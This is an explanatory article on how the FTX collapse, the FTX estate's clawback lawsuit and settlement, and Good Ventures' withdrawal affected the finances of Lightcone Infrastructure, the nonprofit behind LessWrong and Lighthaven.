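# The FTX Collapse and the Finances of Lightcone Infrastructure, the Organisation Behind LessWrong

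## Lightcone's FTX grants and the sudden loss of income in November 2022

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Since 2022 it has owned a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, which it turned into a conference campus and renamed Lighthaven. Its head, Oliver Habryka, began in 2017 with a small team, aiming to revive LessWrong. Activity there had fallen by 2015 to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. Habryka announced a new name and a wider remit in *The LessWrong team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) gives the date as 1 October 2021.

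Much of the new work concerned physical space. In August 2021 the team had opened the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in a WeWork building in downtown Berkeley. It was meant for people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), by Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace, lists monthly running costs of $70,000 for rent, around $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. Including some staff time, that comes to roughly $1.4 million a year. Habryka estimates that between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point.

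Lightcone had no charitable status of its own at the time. Its fiscal sponsor was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a registered charity that received and held donations on Lightcone's behalf and did its accounting for a fee. FTX's grants to Lightcone therefore legally went to CFAR. The docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR as the first defendant in the suit that the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under new management) filed in May 2024. Because CFAR handled its accounting, Lightcone had no public accounts of its own for 2022, and most of what is known about its finances that year comes from comments Habryka wrote on internet forums, often in answer to sceptical questions.

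FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, and in 2022 the company and its founders funded a grantmaking programme called the FTX Future Fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, unable to return its customers' deposits. The trust now pursuing FTX's assets argues that Bankman-Fried had been paying out other people's money. In September 2025 it sued a Bitcoin mining company over $1.15 billion, alleging that most of it came from customer deposits (Bloomberg Government, *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion*, 2025). Charities that had taken FTX's grants therefore lost a funder that November and also had to consider whether the money they had spent belonged to FTX's customers.

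### The grants

While preparing Lightcone's accounts for 2022, Habryka listed the year's income in a forum comment. Besides FTX, the list included two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy recommends grants, chiefly for funding by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. SFF is a grant process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software developer who helped create Skype.

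| Funder | Total for 2022 | Timing, as Habryka listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million | all in August |
| FTX Future Fund | $4 million | $2 million in February, $0.5 million in August and $1.5 million in November |
| Jaan Tallinn | $3.3 million | a loan for construction, with no month given |
| SFF | $1 million | all in November |

FTX's three grants total $4 million, or 42% of the $9.5 million that Lightcone received in grants. Open Philanthropy gave $4.5 million but intended it to cover two years, according to the description copied in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page in the online database Longterm Wiki. FTX's share of the money meant for 2022 alone was therefore probably larger than 42%.

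Other records broadly support the list. The EA Forum's entry records $2 million from the Future Fund by July 2022, which fits the first grant. Habryka dated the last grant to November, but FTX approved it in October, according to the court filings that Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* draws on. The difference matters a little, because a November payment would have left FTX within days of the bankruptcy. October is the better date, since the estate dates its transfers from 3 March to 3 October 2022. Habryka has since called that timeline roughly accurate, without checking each date, and confirmed that all the money arrived in 2022.

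According to Habryka, the grants were spent mostly on the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A spending breakdown he gave in June 2023 makes this plausible. It lists $2.25 million for the offices and some rented houses over the preceding year, $1.2 million for LessWrong, $800,000 for administration and smaller projects, and $6.25 million for renovating the hotel. Without the hotel, the total is $4.25 million, close to what FTX had given.

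The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because FTX gave the October grant as general support, which is interchangeable with other money. If FTX's money paid the office rent, money from other sources could pay the builders. Habryka conceded in 2023 that the building project had cut into the year's funding, and that Lightcone would otherwise still have had a good deal of money in the bank.

### The hotel

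Apart from the grants, FTX put up $1 million for the hotel purchase. A property buyer usually pays a deposit into escrow, where a neutral company holds it until the sale closes. According to the estate, FTX's charitable foundation arranged two payments of $500,000 each to the title company for the Rose Garden Inn, on 13 July and 18 August 2022, from an account of North Dimension, another FTX company. The foundation intended the money as a loan, to be repaid once Lightcone had its financing in place.

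The sale closed on 4 November, and the deposit was due back at about the time FTX collapsed. Habryka says Lightcone's contacts at FTX were gone by then and that the escrow company tried for weeks to reach North Dimension at its usual address, without success. Lightcone then passed on what contact details it had. The estate's lawyers found no sign of repayment in FTX's books and treated the $1 million as money Lightcone still owed.

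Tallinn lent $20 million, which covered the hotel's full $16.5 million purchase price and $3.5 million for building work (Habryka's income list has $3.3 million). A LessWrong post, *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, used the county's property records to trace the lender to a Singapore holding company, which the estate's complaint identifies as Tallinn's. The loan is secured by the property and an assignment of rents, which gives the lender a claim on the rental income if the borrower defaults. Interest is 5%, or $1 million a year, and the mortgage is interest-only, so these payments don't reduce the debt. Counting only the purchase, Habryka described the position as owing Tallinn "~$16MM-or-a-hotel at some point in the future".

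Habryka has put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million in one place and at $7 million to $8 million in another. The larger figure includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring property, which Lightcone bought without a mortgage. Excluding it leaves $5.8 million to $6.8 million, which is consistent with the smaller figure. The June 2023 breakdown gives a similar total, with $6.25 million already spent, some of it on staff salaries, and another $700,000 to come. A fair estimate for the building work is $6 million to $7 million. Water damage and mould were much worse than expected, and Habryka places the final bill at about the 85th percentile of the original estimates.

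Tallinn's loan paid for roughly half of this. Habryka says the rest, about $3 million, came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy, and that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven. That is plausible as a matter of accounting, but it understates how close FTX was to the project. FTX covered the deposit, and the estate alleges that FTX's foundation had been discussing the purchase with CFAR throughout 2022, with the aim of creating a retreat centre for effective altruists.

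Habryka acknowledges FTX's wider influence. FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka later wrote that the campus therefore never had to break even on purely financial grounds. Habryka believes that without FTX, Lighthaven would still have made sense in hindsight, but no funder would have been willing to take the risk beforehand. Making that risk acceptable was probably FTX's most important effect on Lightcone's finances. The grants were soon gone, but Lightcone still had the mortgage it had taken on when money seemed plentiful.

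Whether the hotel was still a reasonable purchase depends on how its cost is calculated and what it is compared with. In 2023 Habryka estimated its true annual cost at $1.15 million. He assumed that the property would gain 5% a year in value, spread $3.5 million of building costs over seven years, and added $700,000 for upkeep. Two WeWork floors had cost $1.2 million a year for 14,000 square feet, compared with the hotel's 20,000 indoors. One commenter, who had looked for offices in Berkeley that year, objected that WeWork charges a premium for short leases and services, and that 20,000 square feet on an ordinary lease was available for $780,000 to $900,000. Habryka agreed that this was also a fair comparison, but noted that the WeWork price included utilities and services.

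Neither comparison is much help to an organisation about to run out of cash, because it can't pay its bills with a rise in a building's value. Before any income from guests, the hotel needed $1 million in cash for interest and about $700,000 for upkeep every year.

### The year without money

According to Habryka, Lightcone had already spent its FTX grants or committed them in contracts when FTX failed. The renovation bills came due over the following months. By early 2023 Lightcone had paid them and had no money left, and it stayed in deficit until around the third quarter of the year. Habryka gives this as the reason Lightcone did not return the money once the fraud came to light.

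The Lightcone Offices closed in the same months. Pace told users in late January 2023 that the space would shut on 24 March. The original plan had been to move the offices to the hotel, but Habryka now wanted a clean break. He and Pace explained to users that he had come to doubt that the community around effective altruism and AI safety was doing good on balance. If it was not, an office that helped its members do more of the same might be harmful. The explanation they gave was not about saving money after the bankruptcy.

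The FTX collapse strengthened this doubt, which predated it. In October 2022 Habryka had set out a long list of worries, including that people who feared advanced AI had been responsible for much of the progress towards it. Habryka had also run the first two EA Global conferences, the movement's main gatherings, and after the collapse felt partly to blame for a community that had vouched for Bankman-Fried. Pace's reasons were more practical. Running two sites took too much of the staff's attention, an office left little room for experiment, and its members had invested less in one another than Pace had hoped.

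There is no strong reason to doubt any of this, since some of it was written down before FTX failed. But the closure also saved Lightcone well over $1 million a year just when it could no longer afford that expense, and Habryka later described the spending cuts of this period as massive. The two might have closed the offices even if the money had still been there, but they could hardly have kept them open for long without it.

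On 14 June 2023 Lightcone asked the public for help. Habryka, in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, wrote that money had been tight since the collapse of FTX and asked for $3 million to $6 million for the next twelve months. The rough plan for it had four parts:

- about $1.7 million for interest on the mortgage and upkeep of the hotel
- about $1.5 million for core salaries, split between the website and the campus
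- $500,000 for projects such as printed books, research prizes and a conference
- anything from nothing to $4 million for clawbacks, meaning demands from the estate for the return of FTX's grants

Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the last item. A more detailed budget from the same month shows $4 million in costs and $1 million in expected rent from organisations using the hotel, so the lower figure of $3 million would have been just enough to keep Lightcone running. The upper figure would have left about $3 million for repayments, less than FTX had given.

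When a reader asked what difference a donation would make, Habryka answered that it would mostly affect whether Lightcone survived, since so much of that year's budget was interest and old commitments. If too little came in, the staff would try to rent out more of the hotel. In the worst case, Lightcone would default on the loan and sell the hotel. A sale might not have cleared the $20 million mortgage, since Habryka later guessed that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel would pay about $15 million.

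SFF made Lightcone a grant in its 2023 round, though Habryka says it was barely enough to cover existing liabilities. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, while $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023). The exit grant was an early step in Open Philanthropy's withdrawal as a funder.

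Private donors made up much of the difference. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million in 2023, together half of what FTX had granted the year before. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Habryka credits these donors, and many others who gave substantial amounts, with helping Lightcone survive the year.

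By the end of this period, in Habryka's words, Lightcone had gone from an "$8M/yr organization to a $3M/yr organization". The first figure doesn't exactly match the June 2023 breakdown, which shows $10.5 million of spending in the preceding year, or $7.3 million excluding the $3.2 million that went into the value of the property. Much of the fall came from the end of the building work, where spending dropped from $6.25 million to a planned $700,000. Closing the offices and rented houses removed another $2.25 million. Spending on staff, software and administration fell only slightly, from about $2 million to $1.7 million. The smaller budget also included new costs for the hotel, with $600,000 for maintenance and supplies and $1 million a year in interest to Tallinn.

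## The FTX estate's claim and the settlement

Lightcone's 2023 cuts addressed the loss of future grants, but it also faced a demand to return the $4 million it had already received, most of which was gone. The demand was based on a part of US bankruptcy law that gives charities very little protection when their donor is a company.

### How an estate recovers a gift

Whoever runs a bankrupt company's estate has to gather its assets and share them among the creditors, which can include recovering money the company gave away before it failed. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows an estate to challenge payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, all but one of the FTX companies filed on 11 November 2022, and the last filed three days later. The two-year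 period therefore began in November 2020, and every payment to Lightcone fell well within it. Under section 544, an estate can also rely on state law, which in Delaware generally reaches back four years.

An estate can attack a payment on either of two grounds:

- Actual fraudulent transfer, where the company made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Only the payer's intent counts, so the recipient may be wholly innocent.
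- Constructive fraudulent transfer, where nobody need have intended any harm. The estate has to show that the company got less than reasonably equivalent value for its money, and that it was insolvent at the time or in similar financial trouble.

A gift almost always meets the first half of the constructive test, because the donor gets nothing of equal value back. The remaining question is whether the donor was insolvent on the day of the gift. FTX's estate later had enough to repay its customers, but that doesn't prove FTX was solvent when it made the gifts, because some of its holdings rose sharply in value after the bankruptcy.

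If a court sets the payment aside, section 550 lets the estate recover the money, or an equal sum, from whoever received it, even if they have already spent it. The Code protects recipients who acted in good faith and gave something in return, but only up to the value of what they gave the bankrupt company. A supplier who had delivered computers to FTX could use this defence, but Lightcone had run offices and websites for other people, which left FTX with nothing it could sell to pay its creditors. Lightcone had spent the grants as FTX wished, which limited what the estate could hope to collect but didn't cancel the claim.

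The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 protects charities from constructive claims over donations of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and over larger donations consistent with the donor's past giving. However, the Act covers only donations by a "natural person", which excludes companies and foundations. It also does not protect donations if the donor actually intended to defraud creditors. The Act did not cover Lightcone's grants because they did not come from a natural person, and the estate could also argue that they were made with intent to defraud creditors.

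A later case shows how the Delaware court applies these rules to FTX's gifts. Goodly Labs, another nonprofit, had received $685,000 in 2022 and asked the court to dismiss the estate's suit. Chief Judge Karen Owens let the fraudulent-transfer claims proceed in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, dated 27 February 2026. Goodly had argued that its money came from FTX's foundation, which was not bankrupt. Owens answered that the same insiders allegedly controlled the foundation and the FTX companies. Each of Goodly's two payments, in March and October 2022, had allegedly passed from the FTX companies through the foundation to Goodly within a single day. On intent, Owens reasoned that the donations had improved the insiders' reputations, which helped to hide the fraud and attract investors. Owens dismissed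 only the unjust enrichment claim, because the estate had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud.

The order came too late to affect Lightcone, but it gives some idea of Lightcone's prospects, even though a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The estate traced the October 2022 grant of $1.5 million to the foundation's own account, so Lightcone could have tried the same defence for that grant. Under the reasoning in the Goodly case, that defence would probably not have ended the suit early.

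### Letters, an offer and a lawsuit

The estate began writing to CFAR in 2023. According to the court filings that Protos draws on, CFAR ignored the letters for months and responded only after the estate filed a discovery motion that October, asking the court to order disclosure. Habryka admits leaving some of the letters unanswered. Everyone he asked had advised getting a lawyer before talking to the estate, and he spent several months interviewing lawyers to choose one. They recommended waiting, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle such claims yet and it could use anything he told it against him. Habryka now thinks following this advice was "kind of a mistake" and says lawyers' advice is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he doesn't feel much guilt about his own decision.

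That same year, Habryka asked Lightcone's two largest remaining funders for money to give back. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for any settlement or return of funds. SFF did not specify whether its 2023 grant was for this purpose, and the grant was too small to leave much money to spare.

Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash reserves. The offer was 17.5% of the $4 million in grants and, according to Habryka, more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. He said the estate rejected it without a counter-offer.

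How generous the offer was depends on whether Lightcone already owned the unmortgaged building next to the hotel and on whom the offer covered, neither of which Habryka has explained. He valued the building at about $1 million in November 2024, so if Lightcone already owned it, $900,000 looks too low as a measure of what it could have paid. A commenter on the EA Forum asked whether accepting the offer would also have meant giving up the claims against CFAR and the company that owned the hotel. If so, Lightcone's own lack of money would have been a weak argument for a low figure. Habryka declined to answer for fear of losing attorney-client privilege.

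The estate sued on 13 May 2024. The docket on PacerMonitor lists five FTX companies as plaintiffs and four defendants: CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC (the hotel company) and FTX's own foundation. The claims were for fraudulent transfer under section 548 and for other recovery of money or property. Habryka had incorporated Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. for future projects, and says that by June 2024 the most it had done was receive a $50 deposit. The organisation that had spent the grants was still legally a project of CFAR, and the estate had addressed all its letters to CFAR.

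The FTX estate sought $4.9 million. The combined figure for 8 July and 20 September is what remains of that total after subtracting the amounts for the other dates.

| Date in 2022 | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2 million | grant |
| 8 July and 20 September | about $0.4 million | smaller payments |
| 13 July and 18 August | $1 million | hotel deposit, in two halves |
| 3 October | $1.5 million | general support, in ten transfers |

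The $4.9 million appears to include the $1 million deposit, although Protos describes the deposit as additional. Protos counts 14 transfers after March. There were ten in October and one each on 8 July and 20 September, so the total must include the two for the deposit. Without the deposit, the claim comes to $3.9 million, almost exactly what Habryka says Lightcone received in grants, so the two sides hardly disagreed about how much FTX had paid.

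The estate and Habryka disagreed about what the money had bought. The estate alleged that CFAR had used a material portion of it to fund Lightcone and to buy and renovate the hotel. The estate had not been through CFAR's books, so it made this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but can't yet prove. Habryka replied that the grants had paid mostly for the offices and the websites, and that no FTX money went into buying the hotel.

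Both sides had reasons to describe the spending as they did. A creditor can try to seize a building but not past office rent, although Tallinn's $20 million mortgage would have been repaid first in any sale. Habryka is probably right about the purchase, because Tallinn's loan covered the whole price. The renovation is less clear, because FTX's general-support grant was interchangeable with the money that paid the builders.

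The Guardian reported the suit in June 2024, alongside claims that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at events in the former hotel. Other outlets, including Protos, followed. The Guardian's headline stated as fact that Bankman-Fried had funded a group with racist ties, and the article took its financial claims from the estate's complaint. Habryka replied only after publication, and forum readers argued over whether the newspaper had asked him for comment beforehand. The Guardian later corrected the article, though one reader complained that Habryka's denial still did not appear until the tenth paragraph.

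Lightcone had spent nearly all of the grants, and Habryka maintained that the $1 million deposit had never been Lightcone's. He told the news site SFGate that the escrow company probably still held it. Readers of the coverage could easily have concluded that Lightcone still had $5 million. A newspaper may fairly report what a serious law firm alleges in court, but a complaint is one party's case, written to win money.

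### The settlement

On 21 June, the defendants and the estate agreed to extend the deadline for the defendants' response. *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (Lever, 2024) reports that a Berkeley nonprofit, evidently one of the defendants, asked the court on 16 July to dismiss the case. By the end of November the two sides had settled, for $1.7 million according to Habryka.

Habryka has described this as returning around half of FTX's money. It is closer to 43% of the $4 million in grants, and 35% of everything the estate had claimed. It would exceed half only if the estate also recovered the deposit from the escrow company, for a total of $2.7 million, or 55% of the claim. Habryka does not say in his account of the settlement what happened to the deposit.

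Legal fees came to about $600,000, another 15% of what FTX had given. The dispute therefore cost $2.3 million, leaving $1.7 million of the original grants. Had the estate accepted the first offer, Lightcone would have paid $1 million less in settlement and avoided much of the legal bill. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on future donations, which is why Habryka says "returning" isn't quite the right word.

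Habryka says defending the case took most of his energy for a year. He had hoped to found a research institute on the future of humanity, to succeed one that had closed at Oxford, but he put the plan aside because an organisation facing a lawsuit was a poor place to start one.

The estate's reasons for accepting less than half are not public, but its own costs were probably a factor. One commenter who followed the bankruptcy closely put its lawyers' rates at up to $2,000 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours of work would cost $1 million, more than Lightcone's first offer. Even if the estate had won completely, the organisations might not have been able to pay the judgment. The estate had used similar reasoning when it settled with the charity Effective Ventures. As a commenter replying to Habryka pointed out, it told the court that suing many of the smaller groups that had received FTX's money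 through Effective Ventures would not be worth the expense.

### Whether Lightcone should have repaid

In June 2024, readers of the EA Forum asked Habryka about the morality of keeping the money, which a legal settlement doesn't resolve. One asked why Lightcone had not returned it voluntarily, given that FTX might have obtained it by fraud. The same reader found this strange because Habryka had written so often about the harm that effective altruists had done through FTX. Another appealed to fairness, arguing that a charity that spends a donation has at least got some good out of it, while the people whose money it was have got nothing.

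Habryka replied that little was left to return by the time the fraud came to light, and that he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to. This is a reasonable defence for the winter of 2022, when Lightcone was heading into deficit. It is weaker from 2023, when Lightcone raised millions of dollars and spent them on salaries, interest and upkeep, choosing to stay open over repaying FTX's creditors. Most donors would want a charity to make that choice, but someone who considers the grants stolen property could fairly say that the victims should have come first, even if Lightcone had to close.

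Habryka also argued that the law is at fault. He noted that several judges have ruled against charities under these provisions while calling on Congress to change them. He wished the 1998 Act had treated foundations or companies as natural persons.

The commenter who had raised the point about fairness doubted that extending the Act to companies would help. The Act gives no protection against actual fraud, so charities would still be exposed after a case like FTX or Bernard Madoff's investment scheme. A limit based on income is also hard to apply to businesses. A grocery chain has thin margins, so 15% of its income could be far more than it can afford to give away. If the look-back period were shortened, a failing company could rush money to favoured charities just before it collapsed. FTX's payments to Lightcone all fell within seven months. The commenter thought insolvent companies owed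 more to their creditors than insolvent individuals did, and suggested that strong protection for large gifts might depend on whether the donor had a proper audit.

These objections are legally convincing. Some rule has to decide whether the charity or the creditors bear the loss, and the charity has at least had the use of the money. But the objections don't show that Lightcone could easily have repaid in 2023. Unless it sold or borrowed against property, any large repayment had to come from other donors, and Open Philanthropy had refused.

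Other charities did repay in full. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, paid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this and the British one $4.2 million. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter thought the charity had no workable defence for the 2022 money but a good one for the 2018 payments, which were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also settled and agreed to return FTX funds. Stanford University told Fortune (2023) that it would return all its FTX gifts.

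Critics most directly compared Lightcone with Effective Ventures, which had resources that Lightcone lacked. Effective Ventures paid with money that had either come from FTX or been given by a donor who knew what it was for. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, the funder that turned down Lightcone's request helped another charity in the same position, but neither Effective Ventures nor Open Philanthropy confirmed this in the exchange where he made the guess.

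Another recipient, Goodly, held out longer and was still fighting the estate in 2026. Wittenberg (2025), in *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*, reported that FTX had agreed to dismiss suits against six political organisations over about $28.75 million. An agreed dismissal often follows a settlement, so the organisations may not have kept all the money.

By the time Lightcone settled, FTX's creditors were in a much better position than anyone could have counted on in 2023. Early in 2024 the estate's lawyers told the court that they expected to pay customers in full, but called this an objective, not a guarantee. They published a plan in May, the same month they sued Lightcone. Under it, 98% of creditors would receive at least 118% of their allowed claims, according to The Block's *Judge approves $12.7 billion settlement between FTX and CFTC*. Part of the money came from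 an investment in the AI company Anthropic. FTX had put in $500 million in 2021, and the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, as Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) recounts.

The 118% is less generous than it sounds because the estate valued each customer's holdings in dollars at the time of the bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were low. Someone who had owned bitcoin on the exchange therefore missed most of its later rise. Lightcone's $1.7 million made almost no difference to what any creditor received, since it was about 0.013% of the $12.7 billion that FTX and its sister company Alameda agreed to pay creditors. Many of the original customers had already sold their claims to firms that specialise in distressed assets, according to Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024). Some of Lightcone's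 payment probably went to those firms.

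## How Lightcone lost most of its institutional funding

By the time Lightcone settled with the FTX estate in late 2024, it had also lost Open Philanthropy as a funder, which had given it more than FTX had. Of its three main funders in 2022, only SFF was still giving, and part of the money SFF would otherwise have given went towards the settlement.

### How Open Philanthropy's money reached Lightcone

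Good Ventures, which pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, has no full-time staff. It relies on advice from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Moskovitz says he deferred to others' judgement "for a really long time", but he could still refuse to let Good Ventures fund a grantee, even one that Open Philanthropy's staff admired.

The grants database lists two rounds of support for Lightcone. The first, described in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, was $4.5 million over two years for work such as the Lightcone Offices and LessWrong. Open Philanthropy dates it to September 2022, a month later than Habryka does. The second was the $2.96 million of October 2023, also over two years, so annual funding fell by about a third, from $2.25 million to $1.48 million. Open Philanthropy had funded this kind of work for years. Its *Center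 for Applied Rationality* lists $1 million in general support for CFAR in 2018 and $375,000 in 2020.

The "exit grant" in the 2023 round was the last money for anything but LessWrong and new projects. Habryka later recalled that Open Philanthropy took six months over his request and then unexpectedly told him it wasn't interested in funding his other work. One of the programmes affected was Lightspeed Grants, which he had built so that donors besides Tallinn could fund projects through it. He had the impression that his grantmakers thought it a waste of time and money. Another forum user thought Tallinn was the natural funder for it, and Habryka agreed that this wasn't a crazy view.

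Open Philanthropy stopped funding part of Lightcone's work eight months before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. That withdrawal ended the remaining support for LessWrong and new projects, worth about $1.3 million a year.

### Good Ventures' exit

On 14 June 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive announced the withdrawal on the EA Forum. Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, apologised to the grantees affected and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. In its own statement, Good Ventures said it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it had expanded too fast and that each new field took up its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the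 grantees' work.

Good Ventures did not name the fields, so forum users pieced together a list from what grantees had heard. The list included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). The research group Rethink Priorities lost support for its animal work, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, but another foundation promised to keep its insect research going through 2026.

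Building the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason, was also on the list. Habryka had received an email about the change. In Lightcone Infrastructure's public appeal of November 2024, he explained that Good Ventures would not fund a project that did almost any rationality community building, even if this was a small part of its work and there was a good case for the rest. Lightcone therefore lost this funding even though it also worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures continued to fund.

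### Three accounts of the decision

Habryka attributes the loss of funding to concerns about reputation. He says that Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might embarrass Moskovitz, and that most of its AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. In a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz grew more concerned between mid-2023 and early 2024. He believes a project had to be obviously safe because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Habryka is also a severe critic of both organisations, and told Moskovitz in 2024 that he thought their grants as a whole harmed the world.

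Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, confirmed part of Habryka's account in a comment on the November 2024 appeal. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive and would probably remain so into the medium term. But he wrote that Good Ventures left the field before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, or for how much, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided.

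Rose's favourable view rested partly on two surveys of people whom Open Philanthropy thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks. About 200 people answered in 2020 and 350 in 2023, saying what had helped them into that work or made them better at it. Open Philanthropy scored each programme by weighting the 2020 answers by the expected value of each person's work, then divided the programme's cost by its score. LessWrong cost $46 a point, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Rose thought the method broadly sensible but rough. It was poor at detecting harm, since people whom LessWrong had put off the field were unlikely to be in the sample.

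The surveys also measured what past spending had achieved on average, but a donor needs to know what additional money would achieve. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so the site might keep much of its value on a smaller budget. Rose guessed that its returns diminish more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, though he called the number "very made-up". He weighed Lightcone's lack of slack and its staff's pay cuts against his doubts about some of the projects Habryka wanted to add. A grantmaker with these views could have renewed the grant in full, cut it again or let it lapse.

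Moskovitz gave his own reasons in a long exchange with Habryka under Berger's post. He at first agreed with Habryka's guess that the dropped fields either hurt Moskovitz's reputation or were "weird" in some way that caused problems. He then withdrew part of his answer, saying that readers had misunderstood it, and objected that "PR risk" was too narrow. He wrote that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also limited, and were harder to replace than money.

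Moskovitz also had a more specific complaint about the rationality community. Its members practise what they call decoupling, or judging an idea separately from its author's other opinions. He thought this made room for people with fringe views, even at events that others hosted, and he didn't want to find that he had "paid for the platform" of somebody he loathed. He named nobody, but one commenter guessed that he meant the political writer Richard Hanania and Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven. The commenter objected that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one.

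Habryka asked why Moskovitz couldn't let Open Philanthropy judge each project by its effect on AI risk. Moskovitz answered that he had tried a "scalpel" first, but that when he made grants, he had not foreseen the results he later disliked. He also no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He said giving through an intermediary wouldn't help, because people would still hold him responsible. For example, people in San Francisco saw him as a backer of the district attorney Chesa Boudin because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Boudin, though Moskovitz had not voted for him. He would rather give up some valuable grants than remain responsible for the community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood).

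That last remark is the best evidence for Habryka's view that Good Ventures left for some reason other than thinking the work was worthless. But Moskovitz described more than a concern about reputation. He also disapproved of how the community behaved and would probably have disliked paying for it even if nobody had found out. Lightcone might have lost its grant even without his decision, since Open Philanthropy had already dropped some of Lightcone's projects and had not decided about the rest.

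### Whether FTX caused the withdrawal

Good Ventures did not mention FTX in its statement, but Moskovitz did in the exchange. While FTX was giving, he had felt that effective altruism was gaining a range of large funders. After FTX collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on the lack of them. He also found that FTX's separate foundation had not protected him from its disgrace, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

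Other evidence suggests that FTX was not the reason. Open Philanthropy recommended nearly $3 million for Lightcone eleven months after the bankruptcy, and Good Ventures paid it. Good Ventures' exit came eight months later and also covered work on shrimp and wild animal welfare, which had nothing to do with FTX. Moskovitz objected to whom the rationality community welcomed, not to its having taken FTX's money. FTX's estate had sued Lightcone a month before the announcement, but he did not give the suit as a reason.

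Several commenters with no part in the decision attributed it entirely to public relations. One pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI risk, and that Good Ventures was mostly staying in the fields that had attracted it. Another suggested that Moskovitz didn't want to keep funding things he didn't endorse, and Moskovitz replied that this described some of it.

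FTX's collapse was probably a contributing cause of the withdrawal, but not the main one. It had more effect on how badly the withdrawal hurt Lightcone, which could have asked FTX to replace some of the money if FTX had still been solvent and giving.

In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. He did not mention the rationality community. Two months later Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" covering Lightcone, and he expected it to last through at least 2026. The restriction applies to Good Ventures' money. Berger had said in 2024 that his staff were open to finding other donors for the abandoned fields, but Habryka doubted that a smaller donor could count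 on them to disregard Moskovitz's reputation.

### Why SFF could not fill the gap

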